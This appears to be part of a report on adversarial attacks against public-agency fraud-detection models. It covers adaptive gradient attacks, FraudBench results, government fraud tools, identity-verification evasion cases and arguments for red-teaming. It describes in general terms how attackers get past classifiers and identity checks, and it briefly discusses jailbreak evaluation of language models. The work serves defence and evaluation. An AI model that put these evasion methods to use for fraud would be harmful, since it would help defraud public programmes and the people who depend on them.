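In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke several defences that worked by hiding the gradient. Suppose the agency rounds the share of the maximum benefit to the nearest tenth before scoring a claim. A tiny change in the amount then usually has no effect on the score. The gradient for that feature is therefore zero almost everywhere, so a standard gradient-based attack won't change the amount. But a fraudster who asks for 60% instead of 90% still lowers his score by 0.45. An attacker only has to calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't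 there, which gives the original weight of 1.5. Athalye and colleagues similarly replaced the parts of a defence that had no useful gradient with smooth approximations.

Two years later, Tramèr and others got past 13 more defences and described how to design adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. They urged researchers to build one for every new defence instead of running only well-known attacks. Vassilev and colleagues add that whoever proposes a defence should try to break it. Building adaptive attacks takes time, which helps explain why so many published evaluations are too easy to pass.

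A failed attack may show only that the test was faulty. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper that reported 70% accuracy against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone who can change pixels by more than 0.5 can turn every picture the same grey, which no classifier can recognise. The attack used in the test had missed this solution. An agency can run the same check by giving its simulated fraudster control over all four features. If he still can't get a claim through, the test is faulty.

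*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), whose authors include Carlini and Athalye, gives several reasons for evaluating defences, including that somebody will attack the system and that evaluation helps measure progress in machine learning. When the concern is a real attack, the harm and the likely method depend on the domain, so an agency needs to test its defences with more than a standard image attack adapted to tabular data.

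### FraudBench

*FraudBench* measures how much the rules of the test affect the result. It compares unconstrained attacks, the same attacks after invalid records have been filtered out, and attacks that are constrained from the start. One version of the constrained attacks only has to produce valid records, while the other also can't change features outside the attacker's control.

The fraudulent claim of 4.95 points shows why this matters.

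| Rules of the test | Altered claim the attack might produce | Score | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | (0.5, 1.5, 0.4, 0.5) | 1.55 | The attack succeeds |
| Invalid claims filtered out afterwards | None left | – | The model is safe |
| Valid claims only | (1, 1, 0.9, 1) | 1.65 | The attack succeeds |
| Valid claims, attacker's own features only | (0, 0, 0.9, 0) | 1.35 | The attack succeeds |

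The filter makes the model look safe because the attack didn't search for claims that someone could file. The third row has the opposite problem, since the claim is valid but requires a wage record that the fraudster can't produce.

*FraudBench* covers four public datasets and three models: a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of those two and a logistic regression. The main white-box attack, CAPGD, is a version of projected gradient descent for tabular data. Square Attack tries random changes and needs no gradient, while HopSkipJump uses only the model's decisions. The researchers repeated the main experiments three times with different random numbers.

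Their main measure is PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraud that the model flags. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of fraud in the data. PR-AUC suits rare fraud better than accuracy does, because a model that flags nobody can still have high accuracy.

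The table gives the results for the undefended neural network under CAPGD. The first number in each cell is the PR-AUC. The second is the rounded average number of valid records for which the attack changed the model's answer.

| Data | No attack | No constraints | Filtered afterwards | Valid records only | Valid, own features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0.433 | 0.075; 0 | 0.433; 0 | 0.079; 94 | 0.412; 4 |
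| Loan defaults (LCLD) | 0.308 | 0.105; 4 | 0.306; 4 | 0.105; 2,071 | 0.105; 2,832 |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0.626 | 0.005; 0 | 0.626; 0 | 0.440; 17 | 0.501; 13 |
| Card payments (CCFD) | 0.683 | 0.598; 0 | 0.598; 0 | – | – |

On the loan data, filtering left about four successful attacks, but an attacker who followed the rules from the start found 2,832. One rule required the monthly instalment to match the loan amount, interest rate and term. The attack recalculated the instalment after each step, and the model ranked applicants just as badly as it had when the attack was unconstrained.

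On the online payments data, restricting the attacker to features he controlled reduced the number of successes from 94 to 4, because the model relied mostly on information he could not change. On the loan data, the restriction did not help, because the borrower controlled enough of the features that mattered to the model. The number of valid successes even rose, probably because the attacker no longer altered fields whose values had to agree with one another. These results are the best evidence here for relying on features outside the attacker's control, but they also show that an agency has to check whether its own model relies on such features.

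The figure of 2,832 needs some care because it comes from loan defaults, and most defaulters are not fraudsters. It also counts changes in either direction, including those that turn a good applicant into a bad one, which no borrower would want. The card payments without constraints are a weak comparison too, because the researchers drew a tenth of the data and tested on a fifth of that, which left only about ten frauds in the test set.

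The changes were also unlike any a fraudster would choose in size. The attack could move a numerical feature by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much a feature varies. It could not change a category at all, because each category is stored as a row of 0s with a single 1, and a step of 0.1 never makes a different entry the largest. The test would therefore not cover a fraudster who goes back to an old bank account. *FraudBench* describes its limit as a stress test and leaves the attacker's costs to future work.

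The choice of rules also affected which model looked best. Under Square Attack on the online payments, the neural network came first and XGBoost last without constraints, but filtering reversed the order. The researchers did not test XGBoost on its own against attacks that respect constraints from the start, although fraud teams often use this type of model. On the card payments, XGBoost scored 0.774 under Square Attack but only 0.002 in a partial test with HopSkipJump. The two attacks may not have worked within the same limits, but a gap this large is a good reason not to rely on a single attack.

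For the defences, *FraudBench* used the strictest rules available on each dataset and reported these PR-AUC scores under attack:

| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Loan defaults | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Card payments (no constraints) | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

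Adversarial training did best on the first three datasets, and clipping, a simple kind of input validation, never helped. The ensemble did worse than a random ranking on the online payments, but it is a different model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of combining models. Adversarial training used the same attack and limit as the test, so it may do less well against an attacker who tries something else. The scores also don't show how each defence affected performance when nobody was attacking, which an agency would need to know before adopting one.

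### Is the field getting anywhere?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that even the simplest problem, resistance to small changes in pictures, remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They also argue that the move to large language models has made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the model gives the wrong label, and researchers can limit how far each pixel may change. With a language model, researchers have to decide whether the output is "harmful", often by using another language model to judge it, and the attacker can write almost anything. Automated attacks on classifiers find worse cases than people do, but the best attacks on language models often come from people. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers cannot repeat the experiments.

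Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that the problems may look harder because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security. Another is that newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues grant that this may be true on average, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case.

Their argument about growing difficulty applies only partly to fraud scores. A fraud classifier still has a narrow task and clear labels once someone has investigated the claims, and an agency can keep an unchanged copy to test. But the agency has no simple limit on what an attacker can do, so it has to work out which claims a fraudster could file and what they would cost him. *FraudBench* shows how much can depend on the answer. The slow progress in defending against small changes to pictures is still a warning to anyone who expects to buy a finished defence.

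### Retraining and random audits

If a model stays fixed, a fraudster who finds a type of false claim it accepts can keep filing claims of that type. Retraining can help the model catch them, but only if the agency has discovered that some of them were false.

Random audits provide the missing labels. Investigators check a fixed share of claims, chosen by lot regardless of score. If the share is *q* and someone files *n* false claims of the same type,

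chance of auditing at least one = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If 2% of claims are chosen at random for audit, the chance that a fraudster has at least one claim audited is 2% for one claim, 64% for 50 and 98% for 200. He can't lower this chance by changing his claims' features, even if he knows every weight in the model. A claim that contains a supplier's hidden trigger is as likely to be audited as any other.

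Audits at this rate mainly give the agency information and do little to deter a single fraudster. At the costs used earlier, he spends 5 to evade the original model and receives 13.5 if he succeeds. Even if every audit exposed the fraud, he would expect to profit unless the penalty was about 30 times the value of his claim.

The agency can also use that information to estimate how many honest people the extra point would flag. Suppose 5,000 claims have the features (0, 0, 0.9, 0), and investigators audit 100 of them at random. If 20 are false, about 1,000 of the 5,000 probably are too, and the extra point would flag roughly four honest people for every fraudster. If only two are false, the ratio is 49 to one. The agency might then leave the score alone and look in the audited files for something the four features don't capture, such as the same forged document in several claims.

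Audits also burden honest people. In the poisoning example, 380 of the 10,000 claims were known to be false. Auditing 2% of the claims at random would mean 200 investigations, of which about eight would find fraud and 192 would trouble honest people. Random selection spreads this burden evenly, whereas a fraud score can place it on the same groups year after year.

Retraining also gives attackers another chance to poison the model, as in the attacks on Tay and Gmail's spam filter. The agency can reduce this risk by having staff review new labels before training and by comparing the old and new models on audited claims before it switches. It should keep those claims out of the training data, because a model tested on claims it was trained on will look better than it is.

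## Fraud detection in public agencies and the attacks on record

Real agencies usually put several checks between an application and a payment, unlike the fictional agency, which has one fraud score. They apply fixed rules, compare applications with other records, ask people to prove who they are, and send doubtful cases to staff. A learned model may do part of this work or none of it. A fraudster who evades the model may still fail another check, and a fraudster may also get paid without ever having faced a model.

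US agencies have added many fraud checks since the surge in fraud during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity*, Evermore and Parker (2026) report from a national survey that state unemployment agencies have greatly expanded their fraud detection and identity checks. Most public figures on how well such systems work come from the agencies that run them, so these figures warrant some caution.

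### How much of Treasury's $4 billion came from machine learning

The US Treasury makes more than 1.4 billion payments a year, mostly on behalf of other agencies. One of its main safeguards is Do Not Pay, a data-matching service that agencies use to check the people and organisations they are about to pay against records of deaths, ineligible organisations and invalid bank accounts. In fiscal year 2024, only 4% of federal programmes had completed the legal steps to use all its databases, according to Treasury's testimony to Congress in *Statement of Renata Miskell* (2026). Treasury now puts participation at 99%, according to FedScoop's *Fighting fraud at financial agencies is 'all about prevention' and collaboration*.

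FedScoop also describes a check that Treasury runs for the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits. When a recipient's bank details change, Social Security asks Treasury whether the new account looks legitimate. An honest recipient with a genuine account should pass this check, whereas the fictional agency's model adds 2.0 points for any new account. A Treasury official credits the check with stopping tens of millions of dollars in fraud.

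Treasury uses machine learning to find suspicious cheques in near real time, which helps it recover the money from banks. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M* calls the process AI, while the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Enhanced fraud detection process using machine learning recovers $375M* uses the more specific term. Both report that Treasury recovered $375 million in fiscal 2023.

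In October 2024, Treasury announced that it had prevented and recovered over $4 billion in fraudulent and improper payments in fiscal 2024, up from $652.7 million the year before. Nextgov/FCW's *AI tools helped Treasury recover billions in fraud and improper payments* (2024) breaks the total into parts that add up to $4.18 billion.

| Source of the saving, fiscal 2024 | Amount | Credited to machine learning? |
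|---|---|---|
| Identifying and prioritising high-risk transactions | $2.5 billion | Not stated |
| Finding cheque fraud faster | $1 billion | Yes |
| Risk-based screening | $500 million | Not stated |
| More efficient payment scheduling | $180 million | Not stated |

Treasury therefore credits machine learning with about a quarter of the total. The list in its press release, which HotHardware's *US Treasury Is Using AI To Fight Fraud* reproduces, mentions machine learning only in the line on cheque fraud. Machine learning may also have helped identify high-risk transactions, since a spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that Treasury uses it to search large amounts of data for possible fraud. But the department would not give details or examples, because of "the nature of the schemes".

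Machine learning explains even less of the increase. If cheque recoveries rose from $375 million to $1 billion, they account for about $0.6 billion of a $3.5 billion rise. The earlier year's figures are also hard to reconcile. Nextgov/FCW reports that the $652.7 million total includes $154.9 million in prevented payments and $346.2 million in recovered ones, which leaves about $152 million unexplained. The $346.2 million is also less than the $375 million that Treasury says it recovered from cheque fraud alone. Treasury may have counted the two amounts differently, so the sixfold rise may not be based on comparable figures.

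The total also covers more than fraud. An improper payment is one that the government should not have made or that it made in the wrong amount, and the mistake may be the government's own.

Miskell's more recent figure is over $1.9 billion in cheque fraud prevented and recovered in fiscal 2024 and 2025 together. If she counts 2024 in the same way as the earlier announcement, that leaves about $0.9 billion for 2025, so the amount has stopped growing. She also projects that about $28 billion in improper payments could be prevented. In her written statement, she credits the whole amount to 19 new data sets, but in the hearing transcript, House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Curbing Federal Fraud* (2026), she credits the data sets and AI techniques together.

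These results provide little evidence of how well a learned model would judge benefit claims. Someone who steals or forges a cheque does not need to get a claim approved, and the bank that cashed the cheque may have to return the money.

### How large the losses might be

The $4.18 billion is small compared with estimated losses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, estimated that fraud cost the government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year from fiscal 2018 to 2022. This estimate, from GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024), was the first government-wide one.

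GAO combined investigation and prosecution records, inspector general reports, and data on fraud that agencies had confirmed. It sorted these data into fraud established through a legal process, detected potential fraud, and undetected potential fraud. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation. As Concord Coalition's *New GAO Report Provides First-Ever Estimate of Government-Wide Fraud* explains, the simulation gives each input a random value from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. Ninety percent of GAO's results fell between the two published figures.

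The fictional agency could do the same on a small scale. It knows of 380 false claims among 10,000. If it assumes that investigators missed between 0 and 400 others, with every number equally likely, 90 percent of the simulated totals would fall between 400 and 760. If it assumes that they missed up to 1,000, the range becomes 430 to 1,330, although the agency has learned nothing new about its claims.

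GAO acknowledges that its estimate is sensitive to assumptions about fraud. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending for the president, disagreed with the estimate, but GAO stands by it. The range equals 3% to 7% of average federal spending commitments, and GAO warns against applying those percentages to any single agency or programme. The estimate also leaves out fraud that reduces federal revenue, so a tax agency cannot use it to judge how much it loses to false returns. Most importantly for the study of attacks, the estimate does not separate fraudsters who adapt to a model from those who do not.

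### A fraud score still in trials

The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC), which Congress created in March 2020 to oversee relief spending, has built a system closer to the fictional agency's. PRAC's director describes this "Fraud Prevention Engine" in *Statement of Kenneth R. Dieffenbach* (2026). The engine was still a proof of concept when he testified in January 2026, but PRAC hoped to use it with federal agencies.

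PRAC trained the engine on a sample of about 5 million applications for pandemic disaster loans. One part looks for unusual applications without using labels. Another uses patterns learned from known pandemic frauds, and a third applies fixed rules, such as flagging an invalid Social Security number. The engine then gives each application a risk score.

PRAC would tell the agency that it found no issues, that it found an irregularity, or that the application showed signs of a fraud scheme. PRAC staff and the agency's inspector general would examine applications in the last group and decide whether to investigate. As in Rotterdam, the score would help choose whom to investigate, but PRAC's engine would produce it before the money went out.

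Dieffenbach estimates that the engine would have flagged potentially tens of billions of dollars in payments if agencies had used it from March 2020. The estimate covers the same period as the engine's training data, so it may be too optimistic about other types of fraud. He also does not say how many honest applicants the engine would have flagged. It can process about 20,000 applications a second, or all 5 million in just over four minutes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have to review 50,000 honest applications themselves, which would take much longer.

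A fraudster trying to evade the engine would face different difficulties with each part. Changing the wording or the amount might help against the learned patterns, but it would not make an invalid Social Security number valid. PRAC also holds more than 15 million potentially compromised identifiers, such as bank accounts and email addresses, used in actual or attempted pandemic fraud, and an outsider cannot easily tell which ones are on the list. The engine also looks for connections between applications, such as a bank account shared by several supposedly unrelated applicants. A lone applicant with a stolen identity may have no such connection, but a ring would need more accounts to avoid sharing one.

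PRAC has also found a great deal of possible fraud without a learned model. It took a random sample of funded applications from three pandemic programmes and asked the Social Security Administration whether each Social Security number was real, whether it matched the applicant's name and date of birth, and whether the person was alive. PRAC estimated from the answers that about $79 billion had gone to applications with potentially stolen or invalid numbers. Some mismatches could be typing errors, so Dieffenbach calls the payments potentially fraudulent. But an applicant with a false number could not have passed this check by changing anything else on the form.

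The Small Business Administration (SBA), which ran two of those programmes, screened loans from one of them with fixed rules and no AI. Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, told the House hearing that the SBA found $4.7 billion in loans that went to ineligible recipients or were used for unauthorised purposes. He recommended choosing the least complex method that works and having a fraud investigator examine whatever an algorithm flags. GAO's *Fraud and Improper Payments* (2026) similarly calls for reliable data and a "human in the loop". According to FedScoop's *Government needs more agency buy-in to fight fraud with tech, officials say* (2026), Dieffenbach agreed that people should stay involved but considered the model much more efficient at flagging possible fraud.

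### California's layers

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) publishes figures for each of its fraud checks. It runs unemployment insurance, disability insurance and paid family leave, which together pay about 2 million workers $22 billion a year, according to *Overview of Efforts to Modernize EDD's Benefit Systems* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). The table shows how many unemployment claims each check stopped from January to September 2024, according to the *Fraud Tools Assessment* that EDD completed in February 2025.

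| Check | Claims stopped | Estimated fraud avoided |
|---|---|---|
| ID.me, an outside identity check | 7,028 | Not given |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection tool | 5,526 | $19.3 million |
| Matching with prison and state hospital records | 525 | $2.4 million |
| Several claims from one address | 31,115 | $153.5 million |
| EDD's own identity checks | 44,376 | $149.5 million |

The search for shared addresses stopped more than five times as many claims as the fraud detection tool. The fictional agency's model adds only 0.8 points for each additional claim at the same address. But the table does not show which checks work best, because a claim stopped at an early stage never reaches the later ones, and EDD does not say how many of the stopped claims turned out to be honest.

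About 1.15 million people started ID.me's identity check for unemployment claims in those nine months. ID.me rejected 72,707 of them and another 67,224 gave up, but the estimate of prevented fraud covers only 7,028 people. Some of the others may also have been fraudsters, and some may have tried again later. Still, the figures suggest that many honest people had trouble with the process. EDD chose another company, Socure, to replace ID.me, partly so that claimants could verify their identity without leaving EDD's website.

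The Thomson Reuters tool is the closest thing to a fraud score in this system. It uses EDD's data and outside sources to assess how likely a claim is to be fraudulent, and staff can see the risk score. But EDD mostly describes the tool's rules and filters, so without more detail, outsiders cannot tell how much of the score, if any, comes from a model trained on labelled claims. EDD itself was still dealing with limits in what Thomson Reuters had told it about the tool's algorithms and rules.

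The California Employment Development Department (EDD) has tested the tool as one would test a classifier. It worked with the consulting firm Accenture to compare the tool's output on past claims with EDD's final decisions (*Fraud Tools Assessment*, 2023). Such a comparison can show how many fraudulent and honest claims the tool identified correctly. In its published account of the results, EDD does not give those counts and concludes only that the tool "remains a valuable resource". The comparison also measures only average-case performance and treats EDD's final decisions as the truth.

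EDD also adjusts the rules regularly, using confirmed frauds and claims it has cleared, to keep up with changes in how both fraudsters and honest claimants behave. This serves the same purpose as retraining a learned model and, like retraining, helps only against types of fraud that somebody has discovered.

An agency that reports preventing a large amount of fraud may still be paying many fraudulent claims. On its website, the California Employment Development Department (EDD) credits ID.me with preventing more than $125 billion in identity fraud. That is almost six times what EDD's three programmes now pay out in a year, although the figure may include pandemic benefits, which were much larger. The California State Auditor (2025) still classes EDD as a high-risk agency, partly because of its high rate of improper unemployment payments, some of them fraudulent.

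### One man and 180 claims

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, keeps ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems. Two of its cases involve public money, and the better documented one happened at California's Employment Development Department (EDD).

*New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California) reports that one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in other people's names between October 2020 and December 2021. He used false identity documents to get some of them through ID.me's identity checks. The claims sought over $7.5 million, and California's Employment Development Department approved dozens of them, causing losses of at least $3.4 million. His sentence also covered a separate fraud against a federal loan programme.

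According to the ATLAS record reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing ID.me Identity Verification*, the automated check judged whether an identity document was genuine and then compared the photograph on it with a new picture of the applicant. The check wrongly accepted the document, but its comparison of the faces was probably correct, because both pictures showed the same man.

This counts as evasion, since the man submitted a false input to get it accepted by a system already in use. But he may not have deceived a learned model, because ID.me judged documents with a combination of AI and other methods. He also did not need an adversarial example computed from a model's gradient, and a human clerk might have accepted the forged documents too. The case is therefore good evidence that automated checks can fail against a determined person, but much weaker evidence that he exploited a weakness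 specific to machine learning.

This was a black-box attack, and it also required very little knowledge. His first step, which ATLAS labels "AI Model Access", was to use the system as any applicant could. He knew that EDD relied on ID.me, and the company's website explained what applicants had to submit. With 180 claims, he could have compared the accepted and rejected ones and adjusted his method, but neither account mentions that he did.

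The Thomson Reuters tool may have played a part that neither account describes. EDD introduced it in December 2020 to screen new claimants for risks other than identity, such as a suspicious mailing address, so it probably assessed many of his claims after they had passed the identity check. Some of the claims that EDD did not approve may have failed this screening, while others may have failed the identity check or been rejected by EDD's staff. The public record does not show where each claim failed, so the case is not evidence for or against the effectiveness of fraud scores.

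ID.me's investigators eventually noticed a possible scheme and referred him to federal law enforcement. They may have noticed what the automated check missed because they could look at many claims together.

In a similar case, KION, a California broadcaster, reports that prosecutors accused a woman of filing dozens of false claims with EDD and submitting fake driving licences through ID.me. Prosecutions cannot show how common such fraud is, because they include only people whom investigators caught.

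### The $76 million in false invoices

The other case comes from Shanghai, where a group deceived the face recognition in a government tax system. The South China Morning Post reports in *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* that the group used manipulated personal information and high-definition photographs to pass the identity check and issue false tax invoices.

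The $76.2 million was the face value of the invoices, not the amount the group stole. A false invoice records a sale that did not take place, and a business might use it to claim a tax reduction or refund. If buyers could reclaim, say, 13% of the amount on each invoice, these invoices would support about $9.9 million in false tax claims. The group might receive only part of that, perhaps as a fee for supplying the invoices. The face value is therefore not directly comparable with California's loss of at least $3.4 million, which was actual money.

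The Shanghai attack fits the definition of evasion more closely than the California one, because the group gave a face recognition system images that made it accept the wrong person. They needed to know what kind of image the system would accept, which they could have learned by trial and error. They did not need to change the model or know its learned parameters, though the word "hacking" in the headline may suggest that they broke into it.

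It is less clear which part of the system failed. If a photograph showed the person whose identity the group was using, the face comparison could have been correct, and the error would lie in accepting a picture as a living person in front of the camera. In that case, a more accurate face comparison would not prevent the attack.

### No documented attack on a public fraud score

In both ATLAS cases, the attacker got past the identity check rather than attacking a fraud score. None of the fictional agency's four features measures whether applicants are who they claim to be. Neither case involved poisoning, and neither attacker is known to have copied a model.

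Miskell's and Dieffenbach's statements and EDD's 2025 assessment do not mention anyone probing, poisoning or copying a public agency's fraud score either. The experiments on banks and public data sets described earlier remain the main evidence that such attacks could work.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Officials wrote these documents to explain their programmes and results to legislators, not to list security incidents. California law also allows EDD to leave out details of its fraud detection methods, and Treasury would not describe the schemes it had stopped. An agency might also have suffered such an attack without knowing.

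Such an attack would be hard to notice in EDD's own figures. From January to November 2023, ID.me stopped about 7,100 potentially fraudulent unemployment claims a month. From January to September 2024, it stopped about 780 a month, although twice as many people a month started the check. The number stopped by the Thomson Reuters tool fell from about 2,000 a month to about 600. These numbers may have fallen because fewer fraudsters applied as pandemic programmes receded, because EDD and its suppliers changed how they counted, or because more fraudsters had learned how to pass, and the monthly totals alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

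## The argument for attacking public fraud models in tests

No public record shows an attack on an agency's fraud score, but Linda Miller of the Program Integrity Alliance argues that US agencies should not wait for one. She wants them to hold red team exercises, in which analysts play the attacker and try to evade, poison and copy a fraud model. Agencies would do this before putting a model into use and at intervals afterwards. Her argument, published in 2026, runs roughly as follows:

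- Agencies increasingly rely on learned scores to find fraud.
- Organised fraudsters adapt to whatever gets paid.
- AI makes that adaptation faster and cheaper.
- Agencies update their models slowly and must give reasons for their decisions, which helps fraudsters learn.
- Agencies should therefore have their models attacked in tests, before and during use.

The argument also needs a premise that Miller doesn't state. An agency has to learn something new from the tests that it can act on, and the tests have to cost less than the fraud they help prevent.

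Sehatbakhsh and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in 2020 from fewer assumptions. They were concerned about any user "of unknown trustworthiness" who can send inputs to a government model. A system that meets the usual security standards may still give such a user the wrong answer, because the attack only requires using the system as intended. In one of their examples, an intruder walks past a surveillance camera undetected because he is holding a particular painting. They recommend evaluating a system against adversarial examples as the first step, and before deployment if mistakes would have serious consequences.

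This version of the argument would hold even if fraudsters never used AI and agencies updated their models every day. But it doesn't help an agency decide how much testing is worth paying for, because that depends on how likely an attack is.

### How much depends on a learned score

In 2020, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues found few machine learning systems in government services. Agencies have adopted more since then. The agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, uses AI "every day" to fight fraud, according to FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has 'longer leash' to fight fraud now* (2026).

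Such statements don't show how many payments depend on a learned score, since "AI" can also mean a program that helps staff search files. Miller cites the $4 billion that Treasury reported for fiscal 2024, but Treasury credited only about a quarter of it to machine learning. The government's most ambitious fraud score, trained on pandemic loan applications, was still a proof of concept in January 2026. The premise is right about the trend, but an agency that stops most fraud with fixed rules and data matching has less to lose if someone fools its model.

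### Do fraudsters study what gets paid?

For her book *Soft Target*, Miller interviewed fraud investigators who described criminal networks that send hundreds of scripted applications, move to call centres when the online ones fail, and change the details when an approach stops working. This is the most direct account of systematic probing, but Miller doesn't name the investigators, the agencies or the number of cases. The networks also seem to have been looking for any way in, and a call centre may not use a fraud model.

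Biometric Update's *AI fraud fuels debate over continuous identity verification* reports more specific figures that witnesses gave a House subcommittee in July 2026. Jordan Burris of Socure, a company that sells identity checks, described three fraud rings. One acquired 340 internet domains, used AI to create 24,148 synthetic identities (invented people, often assembled partly from real details), and filed 35,894 applications with public and commercial organisations in about 30 days. Another carried out 38,241 transactions with 465 organisations in 90 days. The third made more than 60 attempts on government programmes over about five weeks.

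If these figures are right, identities are less scarce than the earlier calculations assumed. The first ring could have used less than a tenth of its stock to supply the roughly 2,050 identities needed to copy a model in the 2016 experiments. It would still have had to wait for answers, and many invented people would have failed an identity check or a wage record match before the ring could learn anything about the score from their claims.

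However, a high volume of applications doesn't show that a ring is probing. A ring that files 35,894 applications learns nothing from them if it never looks at the results. If it were probing, its later applications would change in response to earlier decisions, and Socure's published figures don't include whether they did.

Burris's colleagues found one change that resembles evasion of a model. Fraudsters route applications through home internet connections so that the applications appear to come from the right area. Location is a typical input to a fraud model, and disguising it alters a feature in the sense used here. But this works just as well against a simple rule that blocks foreign connections, so it doesn't show that anyone has studied a learned score.

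David Maimon of SentiLink, another company in the business, told the same hearing that criminals had redirected the methods they developed during the pandemic. EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up* quotes him as saying that his team now tracks them in food assistance, Medicare, student aid and tax refunds. Both witnesses work for companies that profit from concern about fraud, and nobody outside them appears to have checked their figures. Their testimony does match what Miller heard from investigators. Organised fraudsters do adapt, but there is little evidence that they adapt to fraud scores in particular.

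### What fraudsters use AI for

Chad Bungard of the Social Security Administration's inspector general's office said in September 2026 that "the criminals are looking towards AI to commit fraud" (Edward Graham, *AI 'is changing the game' in fraud threats and prevention efforts*, 2026). The same office had briefed Congress in 2023 about a chatbot that deceived the administration's staff (ThinkAdvisor, *An AI Chatbot Duped Social Security Staffers. The SSA Has Taken Notice*, 2023). Maimon also described criminals who combine stolen identities with AI-generated faces to pass video checks at digital banks and tax preparers, using face-swapping software that anyone can get.

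Most of these uses have little to do with the model that produces a fraud score.

| Use of AI | What it gets past | Evidence | An attack on a fraud score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that deceives staff | People | Inspector general's office, 2023 | No |
| Synthetic identities | Identity checks and data matching | Vendor testimony, 2026 | Not in itself |
| Swapped faces in video | Face recognition | Vendor testimony, 2026 | No, but it is evasion of another model |
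| Forged documents | Document checks and staff | Hearing report and Miller, 2026 | No |
| Automated search for claims that pass | The fraud score | No documented case | Yes |

Miller expects the last row to change. She describes AI agents that could fill in applications, upload documents, answer emails, talk to a call centre, and learn from each failure. She thinks they could do weeks of probing in hours.

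How far that is true depends on how quickly the agency answers. The earlier seven-claim search took 14 weeks, nearly all of it spent waiting for letters. An AI agent would save the fraudster from filling in seven forms, but the letters would not arrive any sooner. Against an online system that rejects applications immediately, however, the same search could take minutes. AI also makes it easier to file many claims at the same time, though they would still be conspicuous.

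The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI makes fraud cheaper, but most of it concerns identities, faces and documents, which a test of the fraud score would not cover. An agency with a limited budget might reasonably spend it on those areas first.

### Are agencies slower than banks?

Miller argues that the contest is uneven because a fraud ring can change its methods daily, while an agency has to buy software through procurement cycles that last years and may have to repeat its privacy and fairness reviews each time it changes a model. Biometric Update's *New report warns federal fraud controls are falling behind* describes a Socure-sponsored study that similarly found that public controls often change on annual or multi-year timelines. California's unemployment agency, however, regularly adjusts its rules using confirmed frauds.

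Banks are faster partly because they retrain their models more often and partly because they find out sooner what their models missed. When a cardholder sees a strange payment on her statement, she complains, and the bank gets a label. An agency that pays a false claim in an invented name gets no such label, because nobody complains.

Suppose investigators need 90 days to discover a type of false claim that the model misses. The agency then has to wait for the next retraining, which is on average half an interval away. Fraudsters can therefore use that type of claim for about 94 days with weekly retraining, 136 with quarterly retraining, and 273 with yearly retraining. Moving from yearly to quarterly retraining roughly halves that time. After that, the agency would gain more by discovering the fraud sooner, for example through random audits.

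The legal ground for a refusal usually reveals little about the score, which weakens the other half of the premise, that agencies must give reasons.

### "Real attackers guess"

The best-known objection to Miller's conclusion came from people who work on the same attacks. At a research seminar in Germany in July 2022, several participants from industry said that "real attackers guess", and that practitioners did not see the attacks in the academic literature as a problem. To investigate, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

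Apruzzese and colleagues then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, a neural network that recognises fake websites made to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

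This sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would miss any page that had fooled the detector completely. The study shows that simple tricks are common and can work against a modern model, but it can't show that nobody uses better ones. The paper's slides end with "We cannot prove it (yet)", referring to whether real attackers compute gradients.

Their other evidence is about the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not see inside, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the team in third place 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. In Facebook's spam detection system, the first layers block attacks that depend on many queries, few messages reach the neural network at the bottom, and the sender doesn't get an immediate answer.

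Apruzzese and colleagues examined 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning, 78 considered only deep learning, and three gave a cost in money. None counted the human work that went into an attack.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems and asked each how many queries an outsider could send to their system.

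| Queries an outsider can send | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | about 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | about 15.5% |

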